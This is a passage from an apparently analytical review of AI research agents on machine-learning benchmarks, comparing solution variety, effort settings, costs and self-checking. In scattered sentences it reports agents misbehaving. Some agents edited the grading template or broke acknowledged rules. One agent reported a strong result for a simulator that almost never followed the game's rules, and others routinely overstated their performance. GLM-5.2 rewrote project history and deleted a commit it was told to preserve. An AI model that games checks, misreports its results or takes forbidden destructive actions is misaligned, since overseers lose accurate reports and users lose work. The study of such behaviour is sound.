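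Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, studied this on MLE-bench with 11,000 runs by six models, which took 264,000 GPU-hours. They looked at the first drafts in each run, at most five, and recorded which kind of model the agent planned to train, such as decision trees or a convolutional network (a standard design for images). They then measured variety by Shannon entropy:

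H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of drafts that use design i. If 80% of an agent's drafts used decision trees and the rest used convolutional networks, H would be 0.72. Drafts spread evenly over five designs would give 2.32.

Agents with more varied drafts won more medals. The three stronger models, o3 and two open-weight OpenAI reasoning models, averaged 3.5 different designs among their first five drafts, compared with 2.8 for the other three. The link between variety and medals could simply mean that better models also know more designs. Variety also depended on the scaffold. With o3 in AIDE, decision trees and convolutional networks made up 70% of the drafts, while a scaffold from AIRA-dojo spread about the same share over four designs.

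Audran-Reiss and colleagues tested whether variety itself helps by changing the prompts in two scaffolds while keeping the same model, DeepSeek-R1. The normal prompts for each new draft included the earlier drafts, an instruction to try something different, and an instruction to start with simple solutions and move to more advanced ones later. The altered prompts replaced both instructions with one to propose ideas similar to the earlier ones. The share of tasks with at most two designs among the first five drafts rose from 40% to 70%. On the 22 low-complexity contests, with ten runs of each, the medal rate fell by 6.9 percentage points in one scaffold and 8.4 in the other.

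About half of that drop came from two contests, which involve rewriting English and Russian text as it would be spoken. The low-variety agents kept trying to use T5, a pretrained language model, and running out of time. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other approaches to try. The repeated timeouts also explain most of the fall in valid submissions, from 98% to 92% in one scaffold and 90% in the other.

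So variety helped partly by protecting agents from ideas they could not implement. In the terms used for o1-preview and GPT-4o, this was an exploration gain, although the higher share of valid submissions would otherwise look like a debugging gain. Better debugging might have achieved the same result by getting T5 to work within the time limit.

The other half of the drop, about three or four points, is weaker evidence that variety matters. The altered prompts also stopped asking for more advanced solutions in later drafts, which could have lowered scores regardless of variety. Audran-Reiss and colleagues also tried changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. This had no effect on the medal rate, though it may also have affected code quality.

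Results from outside Kaggle are mixed. In the October 2025 version of *FML-bench*, AIDE and a scaffold called TheAIScientist explored far more varied solutions than Claude Code and performed better overall. The May 2026 version compared six agents on 18 research tasks and separated each agent's search strategy from the tools around it. Neither the variety of solutions nor the amount of computation used was significantly associated with the final score. Agents that improved quickly at the start and kept exploring in a consistent direction did better. Broad search tended to help only where improvements were hard to find, and always building on the best solution so far worked better where they were plentiful. The researchers removed the agents' own code editors and fixed the number of steps, which may have changed the ranking.

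If that pattern holds on Kaggle, fresh attempts should help most in contests where the obvious approach fails, as T5 did. Even there, at least one of the attempts has to use an approach the agent can get to work.

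## Scores and costs at higher effort settings

Raising a model's effort setting often multiplies the cost and tends to raise the score, though the gain is uneven and sometimes disappears above medium effort. On PostTrainBench, where agents train small language models, one OpenAI model scored highest at medium effort, while a later one did better at high effort than at medium. Neither difference is large compared with the variation between runs.

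### What an effort setting changes

Changing a model's effort setting doesn't change its weights, and experimenters can keep the tasks, prompts and scaffold the same too. A higher score then can't come from newer training data or greater memorization of old Kaggle contests, which might explain part of o1-preview's lead over GPT-4o.

The effort setting changes several things at once. At higher effort, an agent usually writes more before each action and may take more steps, which leads to more compaction. If the task has a time limit, longer thinking leaves less time for training jobs.

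Developers also implement the effort setting in different ways, as Sun and colleagues describe. Qwen3 enforces a budget by interrupting the model's reasoning. Kimi K3's training penalised the model for exceeding a token budget. On agent tasks, that budget covered the text of tool calls as well as reasoning. At low effort, a model trained this way may do less work as well as less reasoning, so a test of the setting doesn't measure the effect of reasoning alone.

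### Post-training in ten hours

In PostTrainBench, Rank and colleagues give each agent a small base model, which has learned only to predict text, and ask it to raise the model's score on one test. The agent has ten hours on one H100 GPU. It starts without training data or code but can find both on the web. It may use any training method as long as it does not train on the test questions, change the grading program or submit a different model. If a language-model judge finds a violation, the agent receives the untrained model's score.

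Pairing each of four base models with each of seven tests gives 28 tasks. The tests cover school and competition mathematics, graduate-level science, Python programming, function calling (writing correct requests to other software), creative writing and medical conversations.

The untrained models average 7.5%, largely because they often answer in the wrong format. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt raises this to 18.1%. Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in the original study, reached 23.2%. Rank and colleagues expect agents can reach about 30% just by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers. Score differences below that level may therefore depend more on doing basic training reliably than on finding a better method.

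### Effort tests on PostTrainBench

Rank and colleagues tested two models at more than one effort setting, both in Codex CLI. The spread in the table is the standard deviation across three passes through the 28 tasks.

| Model | Effort | Score | Spread | Tokens per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Low | 15.5% | 0.4 | 1.05 million | 3 h 45 min |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Medium | 19.7% | 2.5 | 0.96 million | 4 h 3 min |
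| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | High | 17.2% | 0.8 | 1.89 million | 5 h 29 min |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Medium | 13.8% | 0.8 | 10.6 million | 53 min |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | High | 17.8% | 3.6 | 29.1 million | 1 h 39 min |

The token totals are comparable only within each model. At high effort, GPT-5.3 Codex averaged about 4,900 tokens per second, far more than a model can generate, so its total must include input that it processed again at each step. The totals for GPT-5.1 Codex Max may count this repeated input differently.

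Rank and colleagues attribute GPT-5.1 Codex Max's lower score at high effort to compaction. The model used almost twice as many tokens as at medium effort, so the scaffold had to shorten the record of the run more often. This explanation is plausible, since in one run the same model broke a rule it had acknowledged hours earlier, probably because the rule had dropped out of its context.

Compaction explains the low-effort results less well. Low effort used slightly more tokens than medium and scored 4.2 points lower, but high effort beat low effort despite using 1.8 times as many tokens. Either something besides compaction affected the scores, or some of the differences are noise. GPT-5.3 Codex improved at higher effort while using 2.8 times as many tokens, so any harm from compaction must have been smaller than the benefit of the extra effort. A better test would keep the model and effort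 fixed and enlarge the context window.

Three passes are too few to show whether medium or high effort scores better. If scores at both settings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points across passes, the averages would have to differ by about 5.7 points to be significant at the 5% level. The largest difference in the table is 4.2 points. A t-test that allows for unequal variances gives a p-value of about 0.2 for both GPT-5.1 Codex Max's drop from medium to high and GPT-5.3 Codex's rise. The smallest difference, 1.7 points between low and high effort for GPT-5.1 Codex Max, has the strongest support, with a p-value of about 0.05. Comparing the settings task by task would make better use of the same runs.

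GPT-5.3 Codex's gain also comes mostly from one test, function calling, which accounts for 2.3 of the 4.0 points under the benchmark's weights. The score on it rose from 14.8% to 45.5%, with spreads of 11.5 and 38.2 points. A small model scores almost nothing on this test before training, and the best agents have raised that score to about 90%, so a few successful or failed training jobs can change the average a lot. Another 1.1 points came from the graduate science questions, where the score rose from 22.8% to 27.7% and random guessing would give 25%.

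*HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data analysis in particle physics, tested Claude Opus 5.5 on one analysis three times at each of four effort levels and scored each attempt as a percentage of an expert's result. No low-effort attempt scored above 11%. The averages at medium, high and maximum effort were 36%, 49% and 38%, but the three medium attempts alone ranged from 8% to 89%. Maximum effort cost $69 per attempt on average, about twice as much as medium, with no clear improvement in score.

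Tasks can also be too easy for higher effort to raise scores. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of agents that rebuild old software, Opus 5's score on each of two tasks was the same at all five effort levels. The researchers had chosen the second task because the model seemed to fail 2 of its 31 checks, but both failures turned out to be grader errors. The model got a perfect score on that task at every level, although the highest setting cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest.

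### Time limits and early stopping

Rank and colleagues also varied the time limit. With one hour, agents averaged about 10% to 12%, above the untrained models' 7.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving at around five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to ten. The team tried a 20-hour limit but abandoned it because agents often stopped well before the tenth hour.

Many agents stopped well before the standard ten-hour limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped after two to three hours. GPT-5.3 Codex used about a sixth of the available time at high effort and less than a tenth at medium. It usually wrote only one or two versions of its training script, while Opus 4.6 wrote three to eight or more.

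GPT-5.3 Codex therefore both worked longer and reasoned more at higher effort. The medium-effort agent might have closed some of the gap if it had continued for another 46 minutes. Within the same scaffold, agents that ran longer tended to score higher, but that pattern also reflects differences between models.

Newer leaderboard entries make it possible to separate the effect of persistence from that of effort. PostTrainBench lists GPT-5.4 at high effort and GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, each with and without reprompting, in which a person tells the agent to continue whenever it stops early. Each pair uses the same model and effort setting, so any difference comes from reprompting or chance. The leaderboard also includes Opus 4.6 with a one-million-token context window, which helps test the compaction explanation, though on a different model. Opus 4.7 took first place on 24 April 2026, five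 days before the GPT-5.5 entries appeared.

In March 2026, the leaderboard's maintainers repeated some runs by GPT-5.1 Codex Max and four other models because agents had edited the template that formats a conversation for the small model. The changelog does not list separate low- and high-effort runs, so the three effort settings may not all have received the same correction, which is another reason to treat the effort tests with caution.

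On this benchmark, the GPU can cost more than the model. Rank and colleagues paid under $35 in model fees for GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2 to attempt all 28 tasks, compared with up to $840 for the GPU. GPT-5.1 Codex Max took 86 minutes longer at high effort, which would add about $4 per task at their upper GPU price of $3 per hour. Model fees for Opus 4.6 were $600 to $750, similar to the GPU cost.

### A designed experiment with 144 runs

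*An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested effort settings on a different kind of research. The data came from 28 sessions of a word game in which 209 players formed words and could ask their neighbours in a network for letters. One task was for the agent to build a model that predicts each player's next action, and the other was to build a simulator that generates whole games resembling the real ones. Each task had two metrics, and the prompt specified which one the agent should optimise.

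He and colleagues ran every combination of these four conditions, two agents, three effort levels, three choices of games to hold back for testing, and two amounts of training data once, for a total of 144 runs. Codex CLI used GPT-5.5 at low, medium and extra high effort, while Claude Code used Claude Opus 4.7 at medium, high and maximum. They excluded four runs because more than 10% of the simulated games broke the rules.

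The design has no exact repeats, but it has about 12 runs at each effort level for every metric. The table shows p-values for the effect of effort on the metric the agent was told to optimise. The third column gives the p-value for any difference between the three levels, and the fourth gives the p-value for a steady trend from lowest to highest.

| Task | Metric | Any effect | Steady trend |
|---|---|---|---|
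| Prediction | How well the model ranks the true action above others | 0.075 | 0.187 |
| Prediction | Improvement on rare actions over a simple frequency baseline | 0.108 | 0.037 |
| Simulation | Difference from real players on six summary statistics | 0.926 | 0.836 |
| Simulation | Difference from real players in how much successive words change | 0.029 | 0.009 |

Because they tested four metrics, He and colleagues set the significance threshold at 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125. None of the overall effects of effort meets it. The steady trend on the last metric would, so higher effort may have helped there, although this is the smallest of eight p-values. The amount of training data clearly affected the six summary statistics (p < 0.001), while effort had almost no effect on them.

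The effect that did survive correction was on a combined measure of performance and cost:

U = ½(s₁ + s₂) − ½(c + t)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the scores on the task's two metrics, and c and t are the logarithms of cost and time, all on a standardised scale. Higher effort lowered U for all eight combinations of agent and metric, and seven of these effects remained significant after correction. But cost and time nearly always rise with effort, so U falls unless the scores rise about as much on the standardised scale. A researcher who would pay a few dollars for a slightly better model should give cost less weight, but He and colleagues did not test other weights.

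Agents searched more widely at higher effort levels, with the median number of candidate models they reported considering rising from three at the lowest level to four and then six. On the prediction task, however, 67 of the 72 submissions used gradient-boosted decision trees, so the wider search rarely changed the kind of model they submitted. This resembles the tabular contests in MLE-bench, where o1-preview and GPT-4o won medals at almost the same rate.

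The choice of approach mattered more for the simulator. On the metric for successive words, simulators designed to match the changes between words had a median error of 0.16, compared with 0.63 for those that replayed or adapted recorded games. If higher effort led agents to the better design more often, that could explain the trend on this metric. He and colleagues report these choices by agent but not by effort level.

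### What the extra effort costs

Sun and colleagues also compared costs across effort settings for eight models. The two agent benchmarks they used, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, consist of general computing and software tasks, so the results may not apply to machine learning research.

The cost comparison includes only tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, so that cost could be measured separately from success. Higher effort therefore could not have raised the success rate on these tasks. Going from low to extra high effort on Terminal-Bench multiplied their average cost by 2.5 for GPT-5.6-sol and by 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 5. On the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, it multiplied the cost by 4.5 for GPT-5.6-sol and by 5.3 for GPT-5.6-luna. The largest multiple across all models and benchmarks was 42.

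Much of the increase came from longer runs. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol averaged 14.7 model calls at low effort and 28.4 at extra high. If every call adds r tokens to the record, which the model rereads each time, the total that it reads over n calls is roughly

r(1 + 2 + … + n) ≈ rn² / 2

Doubling the number of calls therefore roughly quadruples the amount of input the model reads. Calls rose by a factor of 1.93, so input should have grown by a factor of about 3.7. The input charge rose by a factor of 3.5, from $0.17 to $0.60, which accounts for a little under half of the increase in total cost from $0.27 to $1.24.

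Costs can grow by an even larger factor in machine learning research. On AI4AI-Bench, Chi and colleagues found that the median cost of exploration per task rose about 20-fold, from $1.69 at the lowest effort setting to $34.60 at the highest, while the score roughly doubled.

### Tasks that higher effort loses

Sun and colleagues found that models often fail at high effort on some tasks they solve at low effort, so extra effort doesn't only add to what a model can do. The table shows how many tasks six of the models solved on the corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro. The highest setting is extra high for the GPT-5.6 models and maximum for the others.

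| Model | Terminal-Bench (89 tasks): low | High | Highest | SWE-Bench Pro (44 tasks): low | High | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 44 | 56 | 63 | 21 | 23 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 58 | 66 | 66 | 22 | 22 | 27 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 68 | 76 | 73 | 26 | 27 | 26 |
| Inkling | 28 | 32 | 33 | 11 | 20 | 24 |
| Kimi K3 | 69 | 72 | 65 | 24 | 23 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50 | 57 | 62 | 24 | 27 | 32 |

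All six models solved more Terminal-Bench tasks at high effort than at low. Going from high to the highest setting did not always help. GPT-5.6-sol fell from 76 tasks to 73, and Kimi K3 fell from 72 to 65. GPT-5.6-sol's drop was a net change, since at extra high effort it solved five tasks it had failed at high but failed eight it had solved.

With only one run per task at each setting, chance could easily produce a reversal of that size. Suppose GPT-5.6-sol had a 50% chance of solving each of 26 tasks at either setting. On average, 6.5 tasks would then switch from solved to failed and another 6.5 from failed to solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, 13 changes would split eight to five or more unevenly 58% of the time.

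DeepSWE reduces this problem by using four runs per task at each setting. Sun and colleagues counted a task as solved if any run passed. When effort rose from high to extra high, Claude Sonnet 5 still lost 12 tasks and gained 7, so its total fell from 90 to 85 of 113. Sun and colleagues conclude that such reversals occur at rates comparable to chance. The reversals are therefore not evidence that extra effort made any particular task harder, but a single run at the highest setting can still fail where a cheaper run succeeded.

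Higher effort may actually cause some of the drops in score. Terminal-Bench ends a run when the task's time limit expires, and a model that thinks longer is more likely to reach that limit. On SWE-Bench Pro, a run that costs more than $5 counts as a failure even if its solution works.

### Starting low and escalating after failure

Sun and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest effort and trying again at the highest only if an outside check rejects the result. The average cost of this policy is roughly

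c_low + (1 − p) × c_high

where c_low and c_high are the costs of a run at each setting and p is the share of tasks that the first run solves. The policy is cheaper than always using the highest setting when c_low is less than p × c_high. If a low-effort run costs a quarter as much and solves half the tasks, for instance, the policy costs 75% as much. Real savings are probably smaller, because the tasks that need a second run tend to be the longer and more expensive ones.

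Compared with always using extra high effort, this policy raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17%. Kimi K3's success rate rose from 73.0% to 84.3%, and its cost fell by 31%. All eight models solved more tasks, but four cost more, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose cost rose by 88%.

Part of the gain from escalating comes simply from making a second attempt. On DeepSWE, two attempts at extra high effort solved more tasks than escalating, but for GPT-5.6-sol they cost $6.04 per task, compared with $3.80 for escalating. Letting the model choose its effort from the task description, without an outside check, worked no better overall than assigning effort at random.

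Open-ended research rarely has the pass-or-fail tests that often come with software tasks. If an agent on PostTrainBench raises a small model's score to 24%, the experimenter can't tell from that score whether a run at higher effort would have reached 30%. The experimenter could retry whenever the score falls below some threshold, such as the untrained model's score with examples in its prompt, but that would catch only the weakest results. In a Kaggle contest, the experimenter has only a validation score, which can be misleading. A failed first attempt may also have used hours of GPU time.

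An agent's assessment of its own work is a poor substitute for an outside check. In He and colleagues' simulation task, Claude Code overestimated its performance on the six summary statistics in 83% of runs and Codex did so in about half, and higher effort did not help. In one excluded run at maximum effort, which cost $15.37, the agent reported a strong result, but only 1 of its 900 simulated games followed the rules.

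Simpler checks could still catch some failures. Checking that simulator against the rules of the word game would have revealed its failure, and MLE-bench's file checker could trigger a retry when an agent leaves no valid submission. Neither check measures the quality of a valid result.

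## What agents do differently at higher effort

When Chi and colleagues raised the effort setting on AI4AI-Bench from its lowest level to its highest, the average score roughly doubled. Agents also ran more tests, were far more likely to change how models learn, and seldom finished without a usable result. Any of these changes could have raised the score. One of the ten tasks accounts for more than half of the rise among the GPT models, so a single good idea on that task could also have raised the average.

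### Ten training algorithms to improve

During its four hours with a repository, an agent can check its ideas against a quick proxy measure any number of times, but it can't run the final test. It submits only source code, which Chi and colleagues run from scratch for up to 12 hours. They test the last three models the code saves and count the best one. The agent therefore has to write code that will finish and save a working model without anyone fixing it during the run.

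The table compares each repository's own algorithm with the best result from any run. The last column gives that result on the benchmark's scale, where the original algorithm scores 0.1.

| Task | Measure | Original algorithm | Best run | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on programming problems | Share of solutions that pass | 0.127 | 0.138 | 0.11 |
| Reinforcement learning on Sokoban, a puzzle game | Share of boards solved | 0.170 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
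| Distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one) | Accuracy on competition mathematics | 0.436 | 0.449 | 0.12 |
| Reward modelling | Accuracy at picking the better answer (%) | 74.9 | 77.1 | 0.18 |
| Preference optimisation | Share of prompts followed exactly | 0.424 | 0.622 | 0.41 |
| Reinforcement learning for image generation | Aesthetic score | 5.84 | 17.7 | 0.71 |
| Unlearning | Balance of forgetting and remaining ability | 0.887 | 1.03 | 0.21 |
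| Generating molecules | Error on unseen molecules (lower is better) | 65.8 | 63.7 | 0.13 |
| Averaging the weights of 72 image models | Accuracy | 0.686 | 0.701 | 0.14 |
| Pruning a language model | Perplexity (lower is better) | 53.4 | 13.0 | 0.42 |

Agents found large improvements on only four tasks, so those four largely determine the averages.

Codex CLI ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna at six effort levels, from none to maximum. Claude Code ran Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 at five levels, starting at low, and Kimi K3 only at maximum. Each of these 29 configurations attempted every task once. The 290 runs averaged 0.166, and 124 of them scored below 0.1, which is worse than leaving the algorithm unchanged.

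The average rose from 0.094 at the lowest level to 0.196 at the highest. Only the GPT models ran at the lowest level, so this comparison changes the set of models as well as the effort level. For the three GPT models alone, the average rose from 0.094 to 0.204.

### Bolder changes, more tests and fewer failures

The second column of this table covers every system except Kimi K3. The other columns cover the 30 Codex runs at each effort level, recalculated from the published scores.

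| Effort | Submissions that change how the model learns | Codex runs with no usable model | Mean Codex score | Mean without Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 6 | 0.094 | 0.097 |
| Low | 39% | 6 | 0.128 | 0.107 |
| Medium | 33% | 2 | 0.134 | 0.145 |
| High | 49% | 2 | 0.161 | 0.137 |
| Extra high | 65% | 1 | 0.162 | 0.154 |
| Maximum | 64% | 1 | 0.204 | 0.153 |

The clearest sign of better planning is the rise from 8% to 64%. To measure it, Chi and colleagues had a separate language model classify the changes in every submission. Changes to how the model learns included new training data, new sources of supervision, and changes to the loss or the update rule. Of the 263 submissions that the language model could classify, 253 changed the length of training or how often the code saved its progress, but only 122 changed how the model learns.

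The 8% is probably 2 of 25 submissions, so the true share at the lowest effort level is uncertain. Edits also grew longer, from a median of 18 lines in Codex runs to 246. An agent that rewrites more of the code is more likely to change the loss, whether or not it has diagnosed a problem there.

Agents also explored more at higher effort. The median number of evaluations in a Codex run rose from 4 to 16, and the median output rose from 11,000 tokens to 109,000, so agents wrote roughly two and a half times as much text per evaluation. These counts don't measure how different the tested ideas were.

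The evidence on debugging comes from 19 runs that returned no model the evaluator could score, 12 of them at the two lowest effort levels. In eight runs, the agent left no usable code, and four of those workspaces were empty after the agent exited early. In the other 11, the code was complete and began its long run but never produced a valid result, usually because it saved no merged model that the evaluator could load. An agent could have caught many of these problems by checking the output format, so they don't necessarily reflect an inability to fix bugs.

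Some failures look more like quitting. With reasoning set to none, GPT-5.6 Terra cost $4 for all ten tasks, compared with $346 at maximum effort, and it returned no usable model on four of them. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $339 at none, about the same as at low effort, and returned a model every time, so turning off reasoning did not by itself make an agent quit. The Sokoban instructions tell agents to keep exploring while useful time remains, and the tasks share about 70% of their text, so Terra probably had the same instruction on the other tasks.

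As with valid submissions on MLE-bench, the rise in scores in the Codex runs can be split into two parts. Fewer failures account for about a quarter of the rise between the "none" and "maximum" effort settings, and better scores among the usable models account for the rest. Excluding Sokoban, fewer failures account for about 45%.

### A pruning method that retrains the model

One of the strongest submissions shows how planning and debugging can depend on each other. The task was to remove 70% of the weights of OPT-6.7B, an older language model, while keeping its perplexity low. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. The repository's method identifies the least important weights, removes them in one pass and stops, leaving a perplexity of 53.4.

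The agent's first attempt had a perplexity of 572. The agent traced the problem to a forward pass that overwrote the input to layer 0, so the pruning step had been reading data from layer 31 as if it belonged to layer 0.

The final submission had three stages. It chose and adjusted the surviving weights by a different rule, then trained the layers to imitate those of the original model, and finally fine-tuned the whole pruned model on the original's predictions for 666 steps. Perplexity fell to just over 13. The benchmark compares logarithms of perplexity, and the best attainable perplexity is 1, so for a result of 13.0 the fraction of the distance closed is

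f = (ln 53.4 − ln 13.0) / ln 53.4 ≈ 0.36

and the score is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.36 ≈ 0.42.

The agent changed its plan when it decided to train the model after pruning it, since the original method involves no training. It also had to find the overwritten input, or the better plan might have looked like a failure. Claude Opus 5 reached a perplexity between 13.0 and 13.4 at all five of its effort settings, so a result this good did not require high effort.

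In another submission, the agent worked on making its experiments faster. Its task was to combine 72 image models by averaging their weights, and the original algorithm gives each model the same share. Testing one set of shares took about 190 seconds. The agent loaded the relevant weights into GPU memory as a single matrix, so it could compute a new average with one matrix multiplication. This cut the time per test to 0.38 seconds, which would allow nearly 38,000 tests in four hours instead of about 75.

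The agent used this setup to compare five methods. An equal average scored 0.6880 on the proxy images. Adding models one at a time, only if they helped, scored 0.7025. Learning each model's share of the average by gradient descent scored 0.7020, a difference of one image in 2,000. The extra speed led to little improvement on the final test, where no run on this task exceeded 0.701, compared with 0.686 for the original algorithm. This suggests that averaging these particular models could not raise the score much further.

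### How much the bolder changes explain

Chi and colleagues conclude that effort works by making agents attempt the changes that pay, rather than by making each attempt better. Submissions that changed how the model learns averaged 0.226, and the others averaged 0.126. If both averages held at every effort level, the expected score would depend only on s, the share of submissions that make such changes:

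expected score = 0.226s + 0.126(1 − s)

This gives 0.134 when s is 8% and 0.190 when it is 64%, so the shift in share would account for 0.056 of the 0.102 rise, a little over half.

The formula fits well at the highest effort level, where agents averaged 0.196. At the lowest level, it predicts 0.134 from the agents' choice of changes, but they averaged only 0.094. Closing that gap accounts for another 0.040 of the rise. Failed runs explain part of the gap, since the 24 runs at the lowest level that returned a model averaged 0.118. Higher effort therefore seems to have helped agents carry out modest changes better and encouraged them to try bolder ones.

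Even the 0.056 probably overestimates the effect of the bolder changes. Stronger systems make them more often, as Chi and colleagues point out, and those systems might have scored higher anyway. The task may also matter. Adding training to a pruning method raises scores a lot, while no run improved much on the fine-tuning recipe for programming problems. Without Sokoban, the gap between the two groups shrinks from 0.100 to 0.054, and the same calculation gives only 0.030 for the shift in share.

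Between medium and maximum effort, the share of submissions that changed how the model learns nearly doubled, but the Codex average without Sokoban rose only from 0.145 to 0.153. A direct test would be to tell a low-effort agent to change the loss or the update rule, then compare its score with that of a high-effort agent.

### One idea worth nine tenths of a task

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The starting model solves 60 of 512 test boards, and the repository's reinforcement learning algorithm raises that to 87. The agents whose models solved every board replaced reinforcement learning with imitation learning. They generated many boards, labelled each step with its optimal move and trained the model to copy those moves. One agent also let the model play and labelled each position it reached with the correct move.

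On this task, eight of the 29 configurations solved at least 88% of the boards, one solved 55%, and the rest solved at most 27% or returned no model. Finding an approach that worked therefore added about 0.09 to a configuration's ten-task average.

GPT-5.6 Sol's average rose from 0.126 with no reasoning to 0.245 at maximum effort. Without Sokoban, it rose from 0.134 to 0.162. For the three GPT models together, Sokoban accounts for about 54% of the increase.

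The chance of a high Sokoban score did not rise steadily with effort. None of the three runs without reasoning solved 88% of the boards, compared with two of five at low effort, one of five at medium, three of five at high, none of five at extra high and two of six at maximum. A large effect on one task can still be real. Some reasoning may help an agent think of the imitation approach, which was excellent planning, but three runs without reasoning are too few to tell.

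Sokoban also distorts the results for Claude Opus 5, which scored highest at medium effort, with 0.288, and only 0.225 at maximum. The model solved every board at low, medium and high effort but fewer than a quarter at the two highest levels. Without Sokoban, it scored higher at maximum effort than at medium, 0.231 to 0.209. That lead depends on an unusually good result in image generation, and when that task is also excluded, medium is higher again, 0.202 to 0.171. One run per task at each setting is too few to identify the best effort level for Opus 5.

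More ambitious changes can also make a working recipe worse. On the reward-modelling task, all three GPT models narrowly beat the original algorithm when they ran without reasoning but fell below it at maximum effort. Terra dropped furthest, from 75.2% to 66.9%.

### More checking, including of work that was already right

At higher effort, agents also spend more of their runs checking their own work. The best evidence comes from software and command-line tasks. Sun and colleagues labelled the steps in agents' runs with 120 categories from *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) and counted three of them as verification: planning a check, running one, and confirming that a result matches what the agent expected.

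On Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5 took more verification steps at the highest effort level that was labelled than at the lowest. The average rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on tasks it solved at both levels, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both. On the corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models took more verification steps at higher effort, on both solved and failed tasks.

These comparisons leave out tasks where the outcome changed between settings, where extra checking could have turned a failure into a success. On the tasks Sonnet 5 solved at both settings, the low-effort run succeeded with about half as many checks. But it isn't possible to tell in advance when fewer checks will be enough, so a second check may be worth the small amount of extra work when the first answer is uncertain.

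Checking helps only if the agent checks the right thing. In one Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the grader found that it did not, while the low-effort run passed. In another task, GLM-5.2 made more checks at maximum effort but also rewrote the project's history and deleted a commit it was supposed to preserve.

He and colleagues found the same weakness in a modelling task. In all four runs they excluded, the agent had misunderstood the word game's rules for using letters. In the worst of these, at maximum effort, the agent tracked which letters a player had but not how many copies of each, and its own checks may have relied on the same mistaken rule.

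Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) examine this behaviour in more detail in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, using 880 runs in which Claude Opus 4.8 repaired software at four effort levels. The table shows averages per run at the lowest and highest levels.

| Behaviour | Low effort | Extra high effort |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 31.3 | 54.4 |
| Searching and reading files | 14.4 | 27.1 |
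| Editing files | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| Running formal tests | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Runs that review changes after the last edit | 12.7% | 66.8% |

Searching and reading account for 55% of the additional actions. The number of formal tests barely changed, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Agents looked over their own changes after they had finished editing in a much larger share of runs. Much of the extra verification may therefore be rereading, which can catch a misplaced line but does not show whether the code works.

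The extra actions don't appear to be aimless. Agents took 6.1 actions after the last successful edit or passing test at low effort and 5.6 at extra high. Badertdinov and Golubev classified actions with fixed rules, which agreed with a panel of language models on 82% of main categories, so small differences between categories may be unreliable. They do not report success rates by effort.

The length of a run reflects both the difficulty of the task and the ability of the agent, so a longer run isn't in itself evidence of better work. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared 19 coding agents and found that all of them took more steps on harder tasks. This makes failed runs look longer than successful ones when an agent's results are pooled across tasks. But on tasks that some agents solved and others failed, the successful runs were longer in 63% of cases.

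Testing machine learning code often takes much more time and compute than reading it. If the pattern for Opus 4.8 carries over, higher effort would mostly add careful reading before and after each edit. That could prevent a wasted training job, but it can't replace running one to test the code. The Codex runs on AI4AI-Bench, where the number of evaluations quadrupled, suggest that the pattern carries over only partly. Those agents had four hours, a proxy measure that took little compute, and instructions to keep experimenting.

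### How agents search compared with people

More effort would help agents most if it corrected the habits that hold them back. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) looked for such habits by comparing agents with people on seven Kaggle competitions. The study did not vary effort. It categorized each change between versions of a solution in the same way for both groups. The human data came from 430 public notebook histories. The agents were Codex, which works on one solution at a time, and MLEvolve, which searches a tree of solutions. Both used GPT-5.4 mini and had 12 hours.

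People changed direction in 25% of their edits, for example by switching to a different kind of model, objective or validation scheme. Codex did so in 9% and MLEvolve in 58%. After a change of direction, people's next three versions improved more often than they got worse, while MLEvolve's gains and losses cancelled out. How often an agent changes direction is therefore a poor measure of how well it plans, and the same caution applies to the share of bold changes on AI4AI-Bench.

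People also went back to approaches they had set aside. The stronger competitors did so in 9% of the versions where it was possible, and 78% of those returns ended with a better score than the version they went back to. Codex returned once in 658 opportunities, and MLEvolve never did in 344. Codex recovered its lost score after 89% of setbacks, but by adjusting its current solution. This fits with ScienceFlow's lower medal rate without the step that lets an agent return to a saved state.

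Edits that fix an explicit error made up 11.1% of human changes and 1.5% of Codex's. Codex may have needed fewer repairs, or the data may omit some of them. A version of Codex's code counts only if it produces a submission, so repairs to a script that had not yet run successfully may not appear.

Codex and the strongest human competitors both combined several models' predictions into one. In 78% of its edits to these combinations, Codex only adjusted the weight given to each existing model, while the strongest humans most often added a new model. In the human histories, adding or changing a model raised the chance of improvement in the next version by 6.4 percentage points, while adjusting the weights lowered it by 5.8.

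Yan and colleagues then tested whether instructions could change these habits. They gave Codex a planning guide of about a thousand tokens and repeated it every 30 minutes, keeping the model and time limit the same. The instructions were to get a simple version working first, validate on several splits of the data, combine different models early and avoid repeated small adjustments. Codex's scores improved in five of the seven competitions and stayed within the estimated noise in the other two. Reminders on the same schedule but without the planning advice did not help.

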